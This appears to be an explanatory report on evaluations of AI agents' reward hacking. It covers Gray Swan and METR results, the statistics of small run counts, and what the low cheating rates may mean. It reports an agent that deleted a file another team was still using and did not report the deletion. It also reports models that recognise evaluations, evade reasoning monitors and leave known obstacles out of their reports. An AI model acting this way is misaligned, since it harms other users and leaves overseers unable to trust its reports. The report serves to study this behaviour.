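Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, each model had 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% corresponds to a single run. Chance could then easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the difference between either rate and 62.8%.

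The broad definition of reward hacking covered interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check of the free space would have counted the job as a success, and the other team would have discovered the loss later.

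The low rates are good evidence that developers can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating in METR's tests in June, and a later OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither shows what OpenAI changed. It could have repaired faulty tests, penalised cheating that its monitors detected, or trained the model to follow instructions more closely.

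A low rate could also mean that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, or that it has become better at hiding what it does. METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible problems, since those models might have learned to evade detection. It found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had found and reported the problems.

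According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. These omissions matter most on long tasks, where a rater may have time to read only the agent's report.
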